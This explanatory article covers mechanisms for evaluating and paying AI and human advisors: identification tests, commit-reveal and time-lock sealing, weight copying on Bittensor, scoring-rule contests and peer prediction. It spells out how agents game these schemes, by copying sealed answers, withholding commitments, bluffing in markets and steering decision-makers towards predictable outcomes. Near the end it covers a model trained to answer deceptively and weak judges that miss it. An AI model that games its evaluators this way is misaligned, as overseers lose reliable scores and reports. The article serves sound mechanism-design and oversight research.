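| Risky | Risky | Safe | 0 |

This strategy produces bad decisions whenever the advice is to take the risk. The decision-maker follows that advice when it is wrong, to expose the mistake, and plays safe when it is right, to deny the advisor credit.

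If the decision-maker goes first, identification becomes impossible again. An advisor may know that playing safe was a mistake, but it can't prove this because nobody sees what the risky option would have produced. Babichenko shows that any working test would have to give safe decisions a score of at least zero and award ties to the decision-maker. An ignorant decision-maker could then win by playing safe every time. This order is common, since oppositions usually respond to what governments have done. An AI monitor that comments on another agent's finished actions is in the same position.

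### Other tests and other evidence

These impossibility results cover scoring tests, which treat all rounds alike. When choices are simultaneous, an evaluator can avoid most of the bad decisions by treating some rounds differently. Babichenko proposes running the matching test only in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. To give the decision-maker a reason to choose well in the other rounds, the evaluator promises that, with a small probability ε, it will ignore the test and select the decision-maker with a probability that rises with the results of its decisions. The test still identifies the better-informed agent with probability 1 − ε, and the share of bad decisions approaches zero over time. But collecting the evidence is slow, since the 70 test rounds that were enough in the server example would be spread over 4,900 rounds.

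This solution doesn't work when the decision-maker always goes first. Babichenko proves that no test can then both identify the better-informed agent and lead the decision-maker to the best choice every time, as long as the resulting game has an equilibrium. In the proof, an ignorant advisor imitates an informed one. A safe option pays 2, a risky one is equally likely to pay 1 or 3, and the decision-maker has a clue that is right 75% of the time. In one case the advisor knows nothing. In the other it sees the same clue and, whenever the clue is bad, also learns what the risky option would have paid.

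If the decision-maker always chooses well, the ignorant advisor can infer the clue from its choice. The informed advisor's extra knowledge concerns only rounds in which nobody tries the risky option, so the ignorant advisor can fake that knowledge by drawing a result at random with the right odds. The two advisors' records then look the same. It is still an open question whether some test could identify the better-informed advisor if worse decisions were accepted in exchange.

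In another of Babichenko's proposals, both agents forecast the result of the option that the decision-maker takes, and the agent with the smaller average squared error wins. If the advisor doesn't know the decision yet, it forecasts the result of each option. Ties should go to the advisor, because an ignorant decision-maker could otherwise avoid losing by always choosing an option whose result everybody can predict. The forecasts have to stay hidden until both agents have submitted them, or one agent can copy the other's.

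Rewarding accurate forecasts alone doesn't ensure good decisions. In an example from Oesterheld and Conitzer, an expert rewarded by the Brier score prefers recommending an option that is certain to turn out badly over the best option, because the best option's outcome is hard to predict. Babichenko therefore adds a small reward for good results here too.

It is simpler to let the agents take turns as decision-maker. The evaluator can then compare their average results, and both agents have a reason to choose well. For example, the company could assign a random half of its server failures to one AI agent and the rest to the other.

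*Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) lists several known ways to keep forecasts about the options honest when the same person must always decide. One is for that person to give every option some chance of being tried, which Chen, Kash and colleagues developed in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*. Each score is divided by the probability that the option tried would be chosen, so a forecaster's expected score doesn't depend on which option is most likely to be chosen. The drawback is that the person deciding must sometimes take an option they believe is worse.

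Babichenko's results also depend on one agent knowing everything the other knows. AI agents from different developers will often each know something the other doesn't. In that case, a test that selects one agent discards the information that only the other had.

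## Sealing answers until every advisor has committed

To use cross-calibration or Babichenko's matching test, an organiser must keep every answer hidden until the last one arrives, even if the advisors respond hours apart.

The simplest way to seal answers is to collect them privately and publish nothing before the deadline. This is enough if the advisors, and anyone who will rely on the result, trust the organiser not to leak or change the answers. For example, a company choosing between two outside AI agents for its own use has no reason to do either. It can query each agent in a separate session and store the replies where neither agent can read them.

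Private collection is less convincing if the organiser cares who wins. A developer that compares its own model with a competitor's could show its model the competitor's answers, or replace a bad answer once the outcome is known, and outsiders couldn't tell. Some contests also have nowhere private to submit answers. On a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together, anyone can read a submission as soon as it arrives. Advisors then need a way to submit an answer in public without revealing it.

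### Commit and reveal

A commitment seals an answer with a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always produces the same hash, but nobody knows a practical way to recover an unpredictable text from its hash, or to find two texts with the same hash.

1. A generates a long random string and attaches it to its forecast.
2. A hashes the two together and publishes the hash before a first deadline.
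3. After that deadline, the organiser accepts no more hashes.
4. A publishes its forecast and the random string before a second deadline. This is called opening the commitment.
5. Anyone can hash what A has just published and compare the result with the earlier hash. If they match, the forecast counts.

A must wait for the first deadline before opening. If it opens early, B still has time to commit to the same number.

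Opentensor's working paper *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024) proposes this scheme for Bittensor, a blockchain network in which participants called validators score AI models and other services. The scheme needs two properties:

- **Hiding.** Before A opens its commitment, nobody with realistic computing power can tell whether it contains 70%, 20% or anything else.
- **Binding.** A can't open the same commitment to two different answers. Formally, any program that runs for at most a time τ has at most a small probability ε of finding two answers that fit.

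The paper also calls its scheme perfectly binding, but that is too strong. There are far more possible texts than hashes of a fixed length, so some texts must share a hash. The scheme is binding only because finding such a pair would take too long.

An organiser that collects the answers privately can still publish a hash at the deadline, computed from all the answers combined with a random string. After that, it can't alter any answer without being caught. The hash doesn't show whether the organiser leaked the answers beforehand.

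### Guessing what is inside

Without the random string, a hash hides almost nothing about a forecast given as a whole percentage. B can hash every number from 0 to 100 on an ordinary computer in a fraction of a second and see which result matches A's hash.

Omitting the string is risky even when there are too many possible answers to try. *Weight Copying in Bittensor* points out that a validator that gives the same scores in two rounds would publish the same hash both times. A copier that kept a list of old hashes and the scores behind them could recognise the repeat before the scores were revealed.

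The string has to be long. With four random digits, B needs to try about a million combinations, which is quick. With 128 random bits there are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible strings, and a machine testing a trillion per second would need around 10¹⁹ years to try them all. A also needs a new string for every question, because B can read the old one once A has opened it. AI advisors should take the string from a proper random number generator instead of writing one themselves, since another copy of the same model might write the same string.

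### Copying the envelope

B can copy A's sealed answer without reading it. B publishes A's hash as its own, waits for A to reveal its forecast and random string, and then submits the same two values. B passes the check even though the scheme is both hiding and binding.

The organiser could reject duplicate hashes, but with some kinds of commitment B can alter a copy of A's commitment without knowing what it contains. In Pedersen's scheme, a commitment to the number *x* is *gˣhʳ*, where *g* and *h* are public and *r* is random. If B multiplies A's commitment by *g*, the result is *gˣ⁺¹hʳ*, a valid commitment to *x* + 1. When A reveals *r* and its forecast of 70, B can use the same *r* to open its own commitment as 71. This lets B go one point past A's forecast, as in the exploit described earlier, even though B couldn't see that forecast when it committed.

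Danny Dolev, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor addressed this problem in *Non-Malleable Cryptography*, first published in 1991. One of their examples is a sealed auction for a building contract, where a company might underbid a rival without learning the rival's price. A commitment is non-malleable if seeing it doesn't help anyone commit to a different but related answer.

This definition has to exclude exact copies, because anybody can forward a message unchanged. The usual way to block them is to include the advisor's name and the question number in the hashed text. A hashes "advisor A, question 12, 70%" together with its random string. If B submits the same hash, the only opening that fits it contains A's name, so the organiser rejects it. The question number prevents B from reusing an old commitment.

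The advisor's name must be part of the hashed text. If A only attaches a digital signature to a finished hash, B can remove the signature and sign the same hash itself. The function in *Weight Copying in Bittensor* combines a hash with the validator's signature, but the paper doesn't specify how. Cryptographers generally expect a good modern hash function to be non-malleable when used this way, although hiding and binding alone don't guarantee it.

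### Refusing to open

An advisor that can choose whether to open its commitment can withdraw an answer after submitting it. Suppose an organiser asks advisors to open their commitments after the outcomes are known, and ignores any forecasts left unopened. B can commit to 0% or 100% at random on every question, open only the correct forecasts, and get a perfect average score without any forecasting skill.

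Setting the second deadline before the outcome prevents this, but B can still read the answers other advisors reveal before deciding whether to reveal its own. According to Bittensor's *Commit Reveal*, a guide to the network's current system, earlier versions let validators wait for others to reveal their scores, then reveal their own only if doing so would improve their standing.

The same trick threatens systems in which several parties combine secret numbers to produce a random one. Whoever opens last can calculate the result first and withhold its number if it dislikes the outcome. *Commit-Reveal²* (Lee, Gee and colleagues, 2025) proposes randomising the order of opening, with a way to hold participants accountable and a fallback for when someone doesn't open. A random order stops B from planning to be last, but B will sometimes be last anyway, so the organiser still needs a penalty for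 withholding.

In a forecasting contest, the penalty for not opening a sealed forecast can be the worst possible score. Under the Brier score used here, an unopened forecast would earn zero, so B could never raise its score by withholding one. The logarithmic score has no lowest value, but the organiser can restrict forecasts to between 1% and 99% and give an unopened one ln 0.01, or about −4.6. If rewards aren't based on a score, each advisor can leave a deposit, which it loses if it doesn't open its answer.

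These penalties also fall on an honest advisor whose connection fails. The 2024 proposal for Bittensor is gentler. If a validator doesn't open its commitment, its scores from the previous round stand. But this lets B choose between its old and new answers after seeing its rivals'. Suppose B gave a ceasefire a 30% chance last week and has committed to 60% this week. The other advisors then open their commitments, which are all about 35%. B can keep its 30% by leaving its own commitment unopened.

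If the advisors trust the organiser to keep their answers secret, the organiser can instead require each of them to hand over the opening along with the commitment. The organiser can then open every answer on time but can't change any of them.

### Letting the envelope open itself

Time-lock encryption prevents an advisor from deciding whether or when its sealed answer is opened, without giving the organiser the key. Bittensor's *v431 upgrade* describes it as sealing data so that anyone can open it at a known future time, but nobody, including its author, can open it early.

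Bittensor relies on drand, an outside network whose members jointly publish a new value at fixed intervals. A validator's software encrypts its scores so that a particular future value will decrypt them. When drand publishes that value, the blockchain uses it to decrypt the scores automatically. The validator doesn't have to be online and can't prevent the decryption.

An advisor can still seal nonsense instead of an answer. Bittensor's *The V446 Upgrade* (2026) explains that since August the network has marked time-locked commitments that can never open as failed and kept them for inspection. Submitting nonsense helps B much less than refusing to open an answer, because B has to choose to do it before seeing any other answer. B gains nothing if the organiser gives unreadable answers the worst score.

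The organiser also has to make time-locking compulsory. Bittensor's documentation page *commit_reveal_weights_enabled* says that validators may submit either a time-locked commitment or an ordinary hash that they open themselves. A validator that chooses the hash can apparently still let it expire without opening it.

The secrecy of time-locked answers depends on drand. If enough of its members colluded, they could produce a future key early. Software faults are another risk. McClurg (2025), in *drand v2.0 security post-mortem*, reports that a serious vulnerability went unnoticed from June 2024 until 18 February 2025. The developers released a fix the next day. McClurg says nobody had exploited it on any major installation, reasoning that an attack would have been obvious immediately.

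In December 2026 the underlying mathematics also came into question. Halvorsen (2026), in *Buterin*, reports that Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin no longer considers the elliptic curve BLS12-381 comfortably safe. He was relying on unverified reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had used unreleased AI models to find weaknesses, which they declined to describe. The drand network that Bittensor uses is built on the same curve. It also keeps the same public key from round to round, so an attacker who worked out the matching secret key could open every later envelope early. An organiser worried about such an attack could go back to ordinary hash commitments, which don't use elliptic curves, and impose a severe penalty for failing to open them.

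### What B can learn anyway

Even if sealing works perfectly, advisor B can still use advisor A's revealed answers in later rounds, and two copies of one model can give the same answer because they share their training.

An advisor can also learn about a sealed answer without opening it. Encryption usually reveals roughly how long a message is, so B may be able to distinguish a one-word approval from a page of objections. If A answers easy questions quickly, B can also learn something from when A commits. *Weight Copying in Bittensor* leaves open when a validator should commit, since committing early may inform its opponents but waiting risks missing the deadline. An organiser can pad all messages to the same length and publish the commitments together. The organiser should also check that the advisors don't share a memory, a log or a folder of working files.

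Sealing answers cannot stop A from deliberately sending its answer to B. The two can cooperate by agreeing on a forecast before either commits.

### Why copying paid on Bittensor

Bittensor shows what can happen when answers are public and agreement earns money. The network is divided into markets called subnets. In each one, miners provide a service, such as running an AI model, and validators are supposed to test and score the miners. A validator's stake is its own tokens plus those that other people have entrusted to it.

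For each miner, the network calculates a consensus score, roughly the median of the validators' scores with larger stakes counting for more. It then lowers any score above the consensus to match it. A validator's trust is the total of its scores after this step. Suppose three honest validators with equal stakes each divide 100 points among three miners, and a copier with the same stake submits the medians.

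| | Miner 1 | Miner 2 | Miner 3 | Points left after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validator 1 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 95 |
| Validator 2 | 40 | 35 | 25 | 95 |
| Validator 3 | 45 | 25 | 30 | 95 |
| Copier | 45 | 30 | 25 | 100 |

Each honest validator loses five points because it scored one miner above the consensus, while the copier loses none. If scores stay steady, the formulas in *Amplifying the Weight-copying Penalty in Bittensor* (2024), another Opentensor working paper, make a validator's dividends proportional to its stake multiplied by its remaining points. The copier therefore earns about 5% more than an honest validator with the same stake, and it doesn't pay for any testing.

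The copier does better because a median cancels out individual errors, so the copier agrees with the consensus more closely than most of the validators whose work produced it. An honest validator that is right about a miner the others have misjudged loses income for disagreeing.

Bittensor's official guide *The Weight Copying Problem* says that, in practice, many large validators calculated the stake-weighted median and earned more than any single honest validator. If copying spreads, a few honest validators end up doing all the testing. Bad miners then keep their places longer, and good new ones go unnoticed for longer.

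### Testing a delay on real scores

Sealing the scores makes the copier use an old consensus. *Weight Copying in Bittensor* proves that copying can then pay less than honest work, using an example in which the correct scores depend on a new coin toss every round. This example is especially favourable to sealing because the old consensus is wrong half the time, whereas real miners' scores change much more slowly.

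Opentensor ran a simulation with historical scores and stakes from 30 subnets. It added an artificial validator, the copier, to each subnet, with 5% of the stake, and had it always submit the latest visible consensus. The researchers divided the copier's dividends per unit of stake by the median for the other validators, then repeated the calculation with the scores hidden for progressively longer periods. A ratio below 1 means the copier earns less per unit of stake than the median validator.

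| Shortest delay that brought the copier below the median | Number of subnets |
|---|---|
| 1.2 hours | 5 |
| 3.6 to 6 hours | 3 |
| 8.4 to 10.8 hours | 6 |
| 13.2 to 15.6 hours | 4 |
| 22.8 hours | 2 |
| None found | 10 |

Sealing worked on 20 of the 30 subnets by this measure, but the copier's losses were small. On five subnets where a sufficiently long delay worked well, the copier still earned about 95% of the median. *Solving the Free-Rider Problem in Bittensor*, a poster by Liu, Yu and Steeves about the same simulation, reports that the copier's relative earnings fell by 0% to 11% as the delay rose from zero to 5,400 blocks, or 18 hours.

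These losses might persuade other people to move their tokens to an honest validator, but they wouldn't persuade the copier to stop. The copier could instead delegate its own stake to an honest validator, which by default keeps 18% of the dividends as a fee. If an honest validator earns 100 tokens on a given stake, delegating that stake yields 82, while copying at 95% of the median yields 95. **Copying did not become worse than delegating on any of the 30 subnets.** The comparison also leaves out the cost of testing miners, which the copier avoids. If that cost exceeds 5% of an honest validator's dividends, a copier at 95% still makes more profit than the honest validator.

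The results for individual subnets are fragile because the data cover 13,680 blocks, or about 46 hours, and a delay of 22.8 hours is half of that. On some subnets, a longer delay sometimes helped the copier, which the researchers couldn't readily explain. The other validators may also have included real copiers, so the median isn't a reliable measure of what honest work earned.

*Amplifying the Weight-copying Penalty in Bittensor* extends the record to three days, which changes some of the results considerably. On subnet 13, no delay worked in the shorter record, but a delay of five rounds (six hours) was enough in the longer one. On subnet 3, the required delay fell from 19 rounds to 15.

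That paper's main subject is an additional penalty called liquid alpha. Validators gradually build up a claim on a miner's rewards. Liquid alpha changes how fast the claim grows according to the miner's consensus score, to favour validators that recognise an undervalued miner early. On eight subnets, it shortened the necessary delay by two to eight rounds. The paper leaves out the subnets where neither measure deterred copying.

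In a smaller simulation with four miners and a five-round delay, liquid alpha cut the copier's share of dividends from 0.0071 to 0.0053 after a large change in a miner's performance. After a small change, it cut the share by only 6%, and from the eighth round on it helped the copier.

### What the delay costs newcomers

The network can remove miners that score badly, but it protects new ones for an immunity period. A delay uses up some of that period, because a new miner has no score until the validators' first assessments open. On many subnets in the 2024 data, the immunity period was 5,000 blocks, or 16.7 hours. Subnets 3 and 18 had this immunity period, but each needed a delay of 22.8 hours to bring the copier below the median, so a new miner there could have lost its place before its first score appeared. Subnet 14 needed 15.6 hours, which would have left just over an hour of protection.

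Opentensor's researchers advise subnet owners to extend the immunity period by the length of the delay. On subnet 3, this would have raised it from 16.7 to 39.5 hours. The drawback is that bad newcomers also stay longer.

Established miners also get slower feedback. Taostats' *Commit Reveal 3.0* warns that if a miner crashes, its published score doesn't drop until the delay has passed. An operator who waits for the score to drop will almost certainly lose the miner's place.

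In *BIT-XXXX*, HudsonGraeme (2024) proposed using zero-knowledge proofs to avoid the delay. These proofs let a validator show that it ran the required scoring procedure without revealing everything that went into it, so validators could publish their scores immediately. The proposal was still open in 2026. That March, a Bittensor developer replied that the team was planning a more flexible form of sealing because certain subnets still couldn't use the existing one.

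### What Bittensor has deployed since

Commit Reveal 3.0, which encrypts validators' scores for a chosen number of rounds, launched in December 2024, according to Taostats. Bittensor's official guide says the next version added automatic opening. The guide, updated on 3 August 2026, also says sealing is off until a subnet's owner enables it, but Bittensor's official technical documentation says it is on by default for new subnets.

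Both give a default delay of one round, about 72 minutes. In the 2024 simulation, that was long enough on only five of the 30 subnets. Subnet owners can set a delay of up to 100 rounds, but Bittensor concedes that no delay will prevent copying if the ranking of miners hardly changes. It advises owners to design subnets in which miners have to keep improving.

There is little evidence on results. In 2025, The Tao Daily's *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying* quoted a staking company saying that the difference in yield between copiers and other validators was "now negligible". The company was promoting its own service and gave no figures. Bittensor's guides don't report what copiers earned before and after the change either.

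*Bittensor Protocol* (2025) uses data from the Bittensor network to measure what determines rewards, but it doesn't measure how much copying occurs. Validators' rewards correlated at about 0.80 to 0.95 with their stakes, but only at about 0.50 with their agreement with the consensus. The study suggests paying more for agreement to discourage copying. This could easily backfire, because a copier that sees the current consensus can agree with it almost perfectly. It would hurt copiers only if sealing had already made the consensus they can see a poor guide to the next one.

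In July 2026, Bittensor changed the incentives again by launching Root Reborn, under which validators choose baskets of investments for people who stake tokens with them. The Tao Daily's *Yuma Weighs In on Root Reborn's Design* describes an earlier warning from Yuma, a large validator. Yuma expected validators to copy whichever basket had the highest yield and undercut one another's fees until honest selection no longer paid.

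Bittensor's *Releases* also lists an upcoming option called Null Consensus, which would pay validators in proportion to their stakes. A copier would then earn no more than an honest validator with the same stake, but a validator would also earn nothing extra for testing the miners.

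## Setting rewards so that copying does not pay

A reward can fail by giving an advisor a reason to report something it doesn't believe, or by giving it no reason to find anything out. *Weight Copying in Bittensor* treats honesty and effort as separate requirements. Doing the work must earn more than skipping it, and reporting what the work showed must earn more than reporting anything else. A proper scoring rule guarantees honest reporting but doesn't guarantee that an advisor does the work, since B can honestly report a belief it took from A.

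Suppose it costs advisor B $1 per question to learn whether the chance of rain is 80% or 20%. Knowing this raises B's expected Brier score by 0.09 over always saying 50%. If B can't see advisor A's forecasts, B will do the work for a little over $11 per Brier point. If B can see A's forecasts from yesterday, which are typically off by 3 percentage points, working improves on copying by only 0.0009. The organiser then has to offer over $1,100 per Brier point to make the work worthwhile, and B collects about $100 a question for $1 of work.

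### Lotteries instead of a prize for the top score

Monroe and colleagues showed that a prize for the highest total score gives even the best forecaster a reason to hedge. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest without a random element can always make honesty strictly the best choice. Once the rivals' reports are fixed, an advisor has infinitely many reports to choose from but only finitely many sets of outcomes on which it can win, so some different reports must win in exactly the same cases.

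Their solution is to draw the winner by lottery. In the Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism (ELF), each of *n* advisors wins a question with probability

1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (its own score − the average score of the others).

ELF can use any proper score between 0 and 1, such as the Brier score. If there are several questions, ELF averages each advisor's probability of winning across them and draws one winner. The advisors' probabilities always add up to 1, because any increase in one advisor's probability lowers the others' by the same total amount.

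In this formula, A's report affects only A's own score. A maximises its chance of the prize by maximising its expected score, and under a proper scoring rule that means reporting honestly. Hedging, exaggerating and moving one point past a rival's forecast all lower A's chance of winning.

ELF also gives more accurate advisors a slightly better chance of winning. If A correctly says 80% or 20% and B always says 50%, their expected scores are 0.84 and 0.75, so A wins 54.5% of the time. Adding questions doesn't raise A's chance, because ELF averages over them. With ten advisors, even a perfect one has at most a 20% chance of winning. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild technical conditions, no contest with one question and two forecasters can favour the better forecaster more strongly than ELF does if it ranks forecasters correctly and makes honest reporting their best strategy.

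I-ELF, a version proposed for independent questions, holds a separate lottery on each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. In the same example, A wins the prize about 82% of the time after 100 questions and 99.8% after 1,000. Choosing the highest total would pick A more than 99.9% of the time after 100 questions, so I-ELF gives up some accuracy to encourage honesty. It also requires that an advisor can't infer anything about one question from its beliefs about another, which rules out, for example, ten questions about the same election.

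Neither lottery protects A against copying, because if B repeats A's current report on every question, their scores are identical and each has a 50% chance of the prize. Under I-ELF with 1,000 questions, copying raises B's chance from 0.2% to 50%. The theorem that I-ELF eventually finds the best forecaster assumes a gap between the best and the second best, and a perfect copy removes that gap.

Copying also removes A's reason to be honest. In a contest between two advisors, if B will repeat whatever A says, A has a 50% chance of winning whether it reports its belief or a random number. The proof that A should report honestly assumes that A's report doesn't change B's. Witkowski and colleagues allow forecasters to see each other's reports on earlier questions, provided these reveal nothing about later ones, but a standing forecast on the same question doesn't meet that condition.

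### Scoring advisors against each other

An organiser can also use the ELF formula without the lottery, paying each advisor its own score minus the average score of the others. This is called zero-sum scoring because the payments add up to zero.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) solves a problem with forecasts that guide decisions. Suppose a company asks an expert about two product designs, the first with a 50% chance of success and the second with a 25% chance. If the expert is honest, the company picks the first design, and the expert's expected logarithmic score is −0.693. If the expert claims the first design has only a 20% chance, the company picks the second, which is easier to predict, and the expert's expected score rises to −0.562.

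With two advisors and zero-sum scoring, steering the company towards an easy question helps both equally, so neither gains an advantage. Hudson adds a rule that the company acts on the most favourable forecast it receives for each design. If A says 20% and B honestly says 50%, the company still picks the first design, and A expects to lose 0.22 to B. Hudson proves that the company then chooses the best option in every equilibrium, and that among rules that treat all advisors, options and outcomes alike, only zero-sum scoring can achieve this.

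The effect on a copier depends on the number of advisors. The table uses the same forecasts as before, with a third advisor, C, that always forecasts 50%.

| Expected payment | Two advisors, B says 50% | Two advisors, B copies A | Three advisors, B says 50% | Three advisors, B copies A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.045 |
| B | −0.09 | 0 | −0.045 | 0.045 |
| C | | | −0.045 | −0.09 |

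With two advisors, if B copies A perfectly, both earn nothing on every question, so A has no reason to do the work. Earning nothing is enough to deter B if it can stay out of the contest and copying takes some effort. If B has to take part, copying is attractive because it avoids a loss. With three advisors, B takes half of what A would have earned by copying it, and C loses as a result.

Hudson's theorems assume that every predictor knows the true probabilities, so they all expect to earn zero. The theory therefore explains how to get honest forecasts from advisors that already have the information, but not how to get advisors to acquire it.

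An identical opponent can still be useful in training. Hudson trained small models to predict the results of eight possible actions, and a simulated decision-maker chose among those actions. In one version, each model competed against an exact copy of itself, so its score was always zero. It still learned to predict well because the training procedure treated the copy's forecast as fixed and adjusted only the model's own. Models trained without an opponent learned to steer the decision-maker towards predictable actions. Competition between two slightly different versions of such a model removed this behaviour faster than training the model on decisions its forecasts couldn't influence.

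### Paying for what an advisor adds

Another approach, leave-one-out payment, scores the group's combined forecast with and without a given advisor. The advisor's reward is the difference between the two scores.

In the earlier two-clue example, A or B alone has an expected Brier score of 0.79 and the two together reach 0.82, so each earns the difference of 0.03.

If B copies A instead, the combined forecast scores 0.79. Leaving out either advisor doesn't change the score, because the other's identical report remains, so both earn zero. If the organiser doesn't realise that B is copying and treats the two reports of 70% as independent evidence for 84%, the combined score falls to 0.77 and each advisor loses about 0.02.

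An organiser could add the advisors in a random order and pay each one for the improvement it brings when it joins. If B copies A, whichever of the two joins first earns 0.04, the improvement from 0.75 to 0.79, and the other earns nothing. Each earns 0.02 on average, so A is paid something for its work, but B is paid the same amount for copying it.

If a reward depends only on the reports and outcomes and treats advisors alike, the organiser must pay both advisors or neither when their reports are identical. To pay only one, the organiser needs other information, such as who reported first.

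### Paying for improvements on the last report

Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, describes a reward that uses the order of reports. The organiser publishes a starting forecast, and anyone can replace the current forecast with a new one. Once the outcome is known, each advisor receives the score of its own report minus the score of the one it replaced:

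payment = *s*(new report) − *s*(previous report).

If the starting forecast is 50% and A correctly changes it to 80%, A expects to earn 0.193 under the logarithmic score. If B then repeats 80%, it earns zero whatever the outcome. If B moves the forecast to 81% to get ahead of A, it loses 0.0003 on average.

An advisor also loses, on average, by copying an out-of-date forecast. If A has just raised a forecast from 70% to 73% and B moves it back to yesterday's 70%, B's expected loss is about 0.002.

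The payments add up to the last report's score minus the starting forecast's score, because the scores in between cancel. The organiser's total cost therefore doesn't depend on how many advisors take part. For a yes-or-no question that starts at 50%, that cost is at most ln 2, or about 0.69.

B can still earn money from independent work that agrees with A's. In the two-clue example, if A reports 70% and B's own clue points the same way, B should report 84%, and it expects payment for the improvement. B earns nothing only if its information adds nothing to A's report.

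But the rule rewards whoever reports information first, even if someone else found it. If A publishes its forecast elsewhere before entering it in the market, B can enter it first and take A's payment. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2010) note in *Gaming Prediction Markets* that when all traders have the same information, they race to use it.

### When waiting or bluffing pays

An advisor that reports only once does best by being honest immediately. If it can choose when to report, or report more than once, it may earn more by waiting.

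Chen and colleagues show that this depends on how the advisors' information fits together. In one of their examples, a market predicts whether a factory used good materials, and several customers each know whether their own product broke. Each customer's experience is a separate sign of the same fact. Honest reporting is then the only equilibrium, and reporting first pays better than reporting second. The two-clue example has the same structure. The first advisor to report expects to earn 0.082 and the second expects 0.069.

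The opposite holds when the advisors hold independent pieces of information that together determine the outcome. Suppose a proposal passes only if two committee members both vote yes, and each is equally likely to vote either way. A knows one vote and B the other, and the market starts at 25%. If A reports honestly first, it moves the forecast to 50% or 0% and expects to earn 0.216. B can then forecast the outcome with certainty and expects to earn 0.347, so both would rather go second.

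If A can report both before and after B, it can also bluff. Suppose the organiser accepts only forecasts from 1% to 99%, and A knows that its member will vote no.

- If A honestly moves the forecast from 25% to 1%, it earns 0.28.
- If A moves it to 50% instead, it loses 0.41 on that report. Half the time, B knows of a yes vote, trusts A and moves the forecast to 99%. A then moves it to 1% and earns 4.60. On average, the bluff earns A 1.89.

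After this happens a few times, B will stop trusting A and start ignoring its honest reports too. Chen and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in markets with this kind of information. If trading can continue indefinitely, no equilibrium reveals all the information within a finite number of trades. They suggest giving smaller rewards for later reports, and prove that the forecast then converges on the one justified by all the information combined. In the committee example, A would no longer gain by staying silent until its last turn if its last report earned less than 62% of the normal reward.

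### Paying for agreement when the truth never appears

All these rewards can be calculated only once the outcome is known. Peer prediction can work even when nobody ever learns the right answer, because it rewards advisors according to how their reports relate to one another.

Paying advisors to agree doesn't work. If two AI judges grade essays as pass or fail and earn a point whenever they agree, both can say "pass" every time without reading anything. *Weight Copying in Bittensor* describes a rule, from a 2016 paper by Shnayder and colleagues, that solves this by using several tasks:

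1. Both judges grade essay 1. A also grades essay 2, and B also grades essay 3.
2. Each judge earns a point if their verdicts on essay 1 match.
3. Each loses a point if A's verdict on essay 2 matches B's verdict on essay 3.

The essays in step 3 are unrelated, so any match between those verdicts comes from general habits, such as passing nearly everything. Subtracting those matches leaves the agreement that comes from reading the same essay.

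Suppose half the essays deserve to pass and each judge is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Two judges then agree on the same essay with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

| What the judges do | Agreement on the same essay | Agreement on different essays | Average payment to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both read the essays and report honestly | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Both always say "pass" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
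| A is honest and B tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| A is honest and B copies A | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |
| A tosses a coin and B copies A | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

If B can see A's verdicts, B earns almost three times as much by copying them as by judging honestly. A also earns more when B copies, so A has no incentive to prevent it. The two judges in the last row have read no essays, yet they earn as much as any pair can when half the verdicts are passes. The rule therefore requires sealed verdicts.

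*Weight Copying in Bittensor* also suggests adding occasional test questions whose answers the organiser knows. If 1% of questions are tests, the penalty for failing one has to be around 100 times what an advisor gains by skipping the work on a question. This would catch two judges that share a coin toss, but not B copying a competent A, because B would pass whenever A did. To catch B, the organiser would have to give it some test questions that A never sees.

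### When advisors ask the same model

Sealing the judges' answers doesn't help if they can produce matching answers without seeing each other's. For example, human workers hired to label data can all ask the same language model. Their answers then match on the same question and vary across questions, which is the pattern peer prediction rewards.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, correct for this by having the organiser ask a model too. The organiser then picks two different penalty questions to which its model gave the same answer. If both workers submit that model's answers, they agree on the penalty questions as often as on the shared one, so they earn zero.

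Honest workers still earn something after the correction. If the model in the essay example is right 60% of the time, the correction lowers an honest worker's payment only from 0.18 to 0.17. If the model is right 90% of the time, the payment falls to 0.06, because the workers' own reading adds less to what the model already provides. Zhang and colleagues designed the method for tasks where human judgement is the standard, such as rating whether a comment is offensive.

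The researchers tested the method's assumptions on two sets of subjective labels and five language models. After they accounted for their own sample from the same model, people's answers were more strongly related to each other than the models' answers were. The method can therefore catch workers who copy the model on some questions and answer honestly on the rest. But separate answers from a model usually remained related even after this correction, so in practice the method's stronger guarantee doesn't hold for workers who combine their own judgement with the model's answer in more complicated ways.

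An organiser who suspects B of copying A could use A's answers in place of the model's and compare B with a third judge, C. B would then earn zero for copying, while an honest B would earn 0.12 in the essay example. The organiser has to decide beforehand which advisor it suspects, because if it applied the same correction to A using B's copied answers, A would also earn zero.

### Peer prediction for language models

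The essay rule needs short answers that either match or don't. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapt peer prediction to long written answers by using another language model, which they call the expert. The expert estimates how likely one advisor's answer is, first on its own and then after reading another advisor's answer to the same question. The advisor whose answer the expert read earns

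ln Pr(other answer, given this answer) − ln Pr(other answer).

An informative answer should help the expert predict what others will say, including their mistakes. The expert does not need to know the right answer.

Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then retrained it on pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer-prediction score. The retraining restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Using a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly worked less well.

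They also tested whether the scores could distinguish honest models from deceptive ones. Direct judging did worse than chance when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size, but peer prediction still worked when it was more than 100 times the judge's size. Small experts often did better than large ones, possibly because an expert that can't solve the problem has to rely more on the answer it reads.

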